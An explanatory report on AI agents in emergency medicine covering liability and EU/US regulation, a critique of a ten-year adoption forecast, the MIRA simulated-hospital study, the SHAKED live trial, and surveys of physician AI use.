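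A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor may therefore be exempt from device law. The same model would lose the exemption if it interpreted a CT scan or advised patients directly. Device law also depends on a product's intended use, so disclaimers like the one OpenAI attached to ChatGPT Health carry legal weight.

The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation fits LLMs poorly, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues concluded that showing doctors AMIE's reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

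A doctor who uses decision support is normally liable for the decision under malpractice law, and the hospital may share the liability. A patient might also sue the developer, but according to Angelo, there is no formal framework for accountability in AI diagnosis. Bressman's team proposes one based on the AI's autonomy. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for high-risk or restricted functions, while developers would be responsible, including for malpractice, when a model had some autonomy in lower-risk functions. This would give developers a financial reason not to seek more autonomy than their systems can handle.

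Angelo reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician in the loop, and that physicians have warned of the risk to patients. Penn LDI describes a new state law that allows AI to prescribe some drugs. If no doctor signs the prescription, an injured patient would probably have to seek compensation from the company that runs the system.

Other states may follow. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has published one, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider. The bill describes such AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". But a state cannot change the federal definition of a device, so a developer with a state licence might still need the FDA's permission.

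### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. *From Agents to Governance* notes that the Act makes human oversight mandatory for these systems. Hospitals that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training.

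These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses named in the Act, including the triage of emergency patients. The later one applies to AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. Those laws apply in the meantime, which is why Prof. Valmed needed a CE mark.

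The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate patients. Doctors and hospitals are liable for negligence under each country's own law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so patients will also be able to bring claims against the developers of software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but will generally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. That could be difficult if a doctor read the AI's advice and made the final decision.

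## Will AI agents be common in emergency departments within ten years?

By 2036, many emergency departments will probably have AI that follows a patient's visit and offers suggestions. It is much harder to predict whether doctors will keep using it and whether patients will do better as a result. In a live trial of a comparable tool, doctors' use of it fell from 68 to 30 percent, even though its advice was nearly always sound. The ten-year forecast that circulates with the Perspective is little help, because it began as an imagined scene in a news story.

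### From a scene to a forecast

*Science* published its news story on the same day as the Perspective. The story's opening, reprinted on the website Human Progress, begins, "If you walk into an emergency room (ER) in 10 years". The patient sits in the waiting room wearing a blood pressure cuff that software monitors constantly. Later, an AI agent listens while the patient and doctor talk, ready to point out the doctor's mistakes or suggest next steps. The story then describes this vision as something that "may soon be reality" and turns to the Harvard–Beth Israel results. The scene is not attributed to a named forecaster, and no method or probability is given for it.

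On 1 May, Semafor summarised this as a report that in ten years AI agents "will likely be commonplace in emergency medicine". That wording sounds like an estimate about hospitals in general, but *Science* had described one imaginary visit. Anyone who read only the summary could reasonably think the journal had polled experts.

The available accounts of the Perspective do not report that Hopkins and Cornelisse made this forecast. Hopkins and Cornelisse do write that AI models are turning into agents, which may explain the misattribution, but the quoted passages give no date.

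The forecast combines four claims, and some could come true without the others:

1. An agent can follow a real emergency visit and catch errors or suggest next steps as well as a competent colleague.
2. More than half of emergency departments have installed one.
3. Doctors still use it on most shifts, months after it arrived.
4. Patients get the right treatment sooner, or fewer of them come to harm.

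The thresholds are arbitrary, but without some threshold nobody could say in 2036 whether the forecast had come true. Agents might count as "commonplace" once they are installed, but Semafor's full sentence is a much stronger claim because it adds that they will lead to faster and more informed decisions. If each of the four claims is 80 percent likely, provided the earlier ones come true, the probability of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

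### An agent in a simulated hospital

In June 2026, *Nature* published *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, in which Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues tested an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). MIRA runs on OpenAI models from 2024 and works in a simulated hospital record system with no connection to real patients. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), it has 11 tools and can choose from more than 85,000 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test, prescribing a drug or admitting the patient.

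The team used 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of old records from Beth Israel. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. A second AI agent played the patient and answered questions from the documented history.

MIRA usually starts by questioning the simulated patient and making a plan. It then requests physical examination findings, which the system copies from the record. It can order blood tests, cultures and scans, and sees each result only after ordering the test. It revises its plan as results arrive, and finishes with a diagnosis, treatment orders and a decision about admission.

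Doctors worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol compares MIRA with the four board-certified (fully qualified in a specialty) doctors.

| 311 simulated emergency cases | MIRA | Board-certified doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all conditions | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, appendicitis | 100% | 88% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% |
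| Share of available blood tests ordered | 51% | 28% |
| Relevant procedures ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |

The journal's press release, published as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), mistakenly attributes the 78.1 percent to six physicians. The team first recruited six doctors, four of them residents, and added the four board-certified doctors after referees objected that the first group was too inexperienced. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives the mixed group's accuracy as 71.1 percent.

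The percentages imply that MIRA diagnosed 273 patients correctly and the board-certified doctors 243. A lead of 30 patients in 311 is much more reliable than o1's lead of nine in the 76-patient comparison. But each case went to only one of the four doctors, about 78 cases per doctor, so one unusually weak or strong doctor could have changed the result noticeably. None of the doctors was certified in emergency medicine, because Germany has no such certification.

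In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Wei Xing attributes most of MIRA's lead over the doctors to conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. The case numbers partly support this, since those two conditions make up 85 of the 311 cases but account for about 12 of MIRA's 30 extra correct diagnoses. Both MIRA and the doctors did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit.

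Xing also suggests that MIRA may have been more accurate because it ordered nearly twice as many blood tests as the doctors. This is plausible, and the extra tests make the comparison less even. They are a smaller concern than the extra testing by o1-preview and o3, because an additional blood test usually costs little and MIRA ordered fewer scans.

MIRA also had a different role from the agent in the *Science* scene. It took the doctor's place, questioning the patient and giving the orders, while the imagined agent listens to a doctor do these things and speaks up about mistakes. The simulation included no speech and no doctor to correct, so it tested a more independent role than the one in the forecast.

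### What replaying old cases cannot show

Kather's team left out patients whose emergency doctors had started with the wrong diagnosis, who are among those an agent that flags mistakes would help most. The study included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis on leaving hospital. The team explain in the published peer review that they wanted to exclude people who had entered hospital under a completely different working diagnosis. This was sensible for a fair test, because the first day's records might not contain enough evidence for anyone to find the right answer.

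The patients who remained were also unusually easy to interview. The simulated patient's answers came from hospital summaries that clinicians had written after they knew the diagnosis. One referee called this simulated patient a "perfect historian", who describes symptoms more clearly and logically than a real patient would. The researchers found no leaks of the diagnosis in 933 checks, and MIRA's accuracy held up when the patient was very anxious or spoke only French or German. But these tests cannot show how MIRA would cope with someone who forgets to mention a symptom, because the summaries contain only what somebody eventually found out.

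Old records also lack the results of tests that nobody did. When MIRA ordered such a test, the system returned "N/A". Microsoft's researchers had replaced a similar reply with invented results because it gave a clue. Kather's team argued that invented results could be dangerously inaccurate for patients with several illnesses and long lists of medicines. They compared the missing result to a broken laboratory machine. Both approaches have drawbacks, and neither can show what would have happened if the hospital had followed a different plan.

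The most serious limit of a replay is that a fixed record cannot respond to what MIRA does. If MIRA prescribes the wrong drug, the simulated patient does not get worse, and if it orders an unnecessary scan, nobody else waits longer for the machine. This matters in emergency medicine, which consists largely of acting early and watching how the patient responds.

Another problem with scoring against old records is that it rewards an agent for doing what the hospital did. In the first draft of the paper, MIRA matched 94.6 percent of the medicines patients were already taking, and the doctors matched 5.1 percent. A referee pointed out that the scoring gave doctors no credit for writing "continue home meds", which they often did and which is normal practice. After the team corrected this, the board-certified doctors still differed from the record in 11.5 percent of their decisions about these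 medicines, and some of those differences may have been good care.

All of the original patients had been ill enough for admission, so the team wrote 80 more cases that included patients who could go home. MIRA did not miss anyone who needed admission. Topol reports that it recommended admission more often than the doctors did, and he attributes this to its lack of economic incentives. Admitting patients more readily might save a life, but in a crowded department each unnecessary admission takes a bed from someone else.

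OpenAI may have trained its models on MIMIC-IV, since the database is public, so the study is weak evidence of how often an agent would be right in a real emergency department. It is still good evidence that an agent can work through a case coherently from the first question to the treatment orders.

### SHAKED in a working department

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED in live emergency care. SHAKED combines several LLMs to support doctors' decisions. For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit could use it while a parallel unit worked as usual. The researchers followed 1,138 patients across the two units.

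Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. With a sample this small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be as high as about 5 percent. Patients stayed for 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.077).

Doctors' use fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study period. Each additional hour on shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 38). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 68 percent chance is odds of about 2.1 to 1. For a doctor who starts a shift at that level, four more hours would multiply the odds by

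0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27,

which lowers the chance of using the tool to about 36 percent. After seven hours it would be about 18 percent.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is a reasonable explanation for the fall within a shift, though doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess towards the end. It does not explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors normally rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool could help with. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it.

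Low use makes any benefit harder to detect. If SHAKED shortened a visit by 20 minutes whenever a doctor used it, and doctors used it for half of their patients, the average stay would fall by only 10 minutes. A trial of this size could easily miss that difference, because visits last nearly five hours and vary widely in length. Patients could also still wait for a hospital bed or a scan, since a diagnostic tool doesn't add beds or scanner staff.

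A system that is evidently the same one has been running at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, since early 2026, and its developers are much more positive about it. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) reports their claims that it has cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. The hospital's director expects emergency queues to disappear "within a short time".

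The trial gives little support for savings this large. If the hospital admitted a third of its emergency patients, saving an hour on each admitted patient would shorten the average stay by about 20 minutes, but length of stay was the same in the two units. The trial and the developers may have measured different periods and different versions of the system, but the developers' figures, as reported, lack a comparison group like the trial's.

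The hospital's individual cases are more persuasive evidence of what such a tool can detect. A young woman arrived with sudden paralysis on one side of her face, and doctors prepared to treat her for a stroke. Shaked flagged a complex dental procedure she had undergone two weeks earlier, and a specialist found an acute gum infection. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), an account from the hospital's American supporters, says this spared her an unnecessary emergency CT scan. But hospitals choose such stories because they ended well. A full count would include wrong alerts, and a wrong suggestion to look beyond a stroke could delay urgent treatment.

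Rambam's system already resembles part of the scene imagined in *Science*. It follows the records of every patient in the department and sends alerts to doctors' computers, though it is not reported to listen to consultations. One hospital has installed something close to the imagined agent ten years early, but that is little evidence of how soon thousands of others will.

### How many doctors use AI now?

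Surveys show that doctors are adopting AI quickly, but mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Its summary says that more than 80 percent use AI professionally, but the detailed figure of 81 percent combines 72 percent who use at least one application with 9 percent who are unsure which ones their practice offers.

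Only 17 percent use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. If the share kept rising by 2.5 points a year, it would reach about 42 percent in 2036. This linear projection is unreliable, though, because the share using AI to summarise research and standards of care tripled over the same two years, from 13 to 39 percent.

Emergency doctors may be further ahead. For *Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians*, Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 362 emergency physicians in Japan in mid-2025 and found that 290 (80.1 percent) had used LLMs. Of these users, 43.1 percent had used them for clinical decision support, which appears to be 125 people, or about 35 percent of everyone surveyed. Doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer an online questionnaire, so the true figure could be lower.

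These doctors mostly described their own use of LLMs, which is different from working in a department with an agent. None of the surveys measured how many emergency departments have installed one, so they are better evidence of doctors' willingness to use AI than of progress towards the forecast.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Note-taking may be the most practical route to the *Science* scene. Doximity, an American network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, surveyed 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties, none of them emergency medicine. The share using AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes rose from 20 percent in spring 2025 to 29 percent the following winter. A hospital with such a system already has the microphone, the connection to the record and the patient's consent. Adding diagnostic suggestions would be much easier than introducing an agent from scratch,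 although it could change how regulators classify the product.

The models are also improving faster than researchers can publish. The Decoder describes an experiment with Google's AMIE, which appeared in *Nature* on the same day as MIRA. AMIE's specialised design greatly improved the results of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but added almost nothing to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. If this holds more widely, hospitals will not need a custom-built medical agent. They could use MIRA's public code to connect a good general model to their records.

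Younger physicians' greater use of LLMs also favours adoption. In Okada's survey, 95.3 percent of physicians under 40 had used LLMs, compared with 69.0 percent of those aged 60 or over, many of whom will have retired by 2036. An unnamed startup chief executive cited by Semafor thinks the ten-year timeline should be shorter, but someone who sells medical AI has an obvious commercial interest in faster adoption.

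### Reasons to expect slower adoption

The SHAKED trial suggests that persuading doctors to keep using a tool may be harder than building it. The agent in the *Science* scene would avoid one of the trial's problems because it alerts doctors unprompted instead of relying on a tired doctor to open a program, although interruptions have drawbacks too.

Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day and its doctors make a serious mistake with four of them. An agent that catches 80 percent of these mistakes, and wrongly objects to 5 percent of the other patients' care, would raise about three correct alarms and ten false ones. Doctors who find that three alarms in four are wrong may start ignoring them all. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of AI Consult's red alerts, even though experts considered most of the alerts sound.

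David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, raised the same difficulty in an NPR story. He called the model in the Harvard–Beth Israel study "possibly ready for prime time", but said that nobody yet knows how to fit it into clinical work so that it improves care.

Hospitals and doctors also want rules. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 percent said validated safety and effectiveness would be important to adoption, and clear liability for errors ranked highest among possible regulatory changes. Only 8 percent of doctors in Doximity's survey said their institution had a clear process for making decisions about AI. Certification and liability law could take years to settle, and cautious hospitals may wait until then to adopt AI agents.

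Professional resistance is probably a weaker obstacle to this forecast. Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, found that some American emergency physicians worry about job loss, privacy law and bias. In March 2026, several organisations in the specialty agreed that emergency physicians should keep authority over patient care and that AI should enhance their judgement (ACEP, *Leading EM organizations issue consensus statement on artificial intelligence in EM*, 2026). The agreement is compatible with an agent that listens and makes suggestions, but not with one that works alone, as MIRA did in simulation.

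Rodman's doubt is about the model's ability. He acknowledged in the same NPR story that it would probably not have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Such records contain thousands of results, repeated notes and diagnoses that doctors later abandoned. This is a stronger reason to expect slow progress on hospital wards than in emergency departments, where most visits last hours. But many emergency patients are old and have been in hospital often, and the important clue may be in a note from years ago. Shaked's discovery of the dental procedure shows that software can sometimes find such a clue, although in that case it only had to look back two weeks.

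Evidence that AI agents help patients will probably come last. Topol wants randomised trials that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and both together, but he does not expect them soon, because they would be hard to fund and the models keep changing. A three-year trial that began in 2028 would produce results in 2031 for a model that most hospitals had already replaced. Many departments will therefore have to decide whether to install an agent before anyone knows if that version helps their patients.
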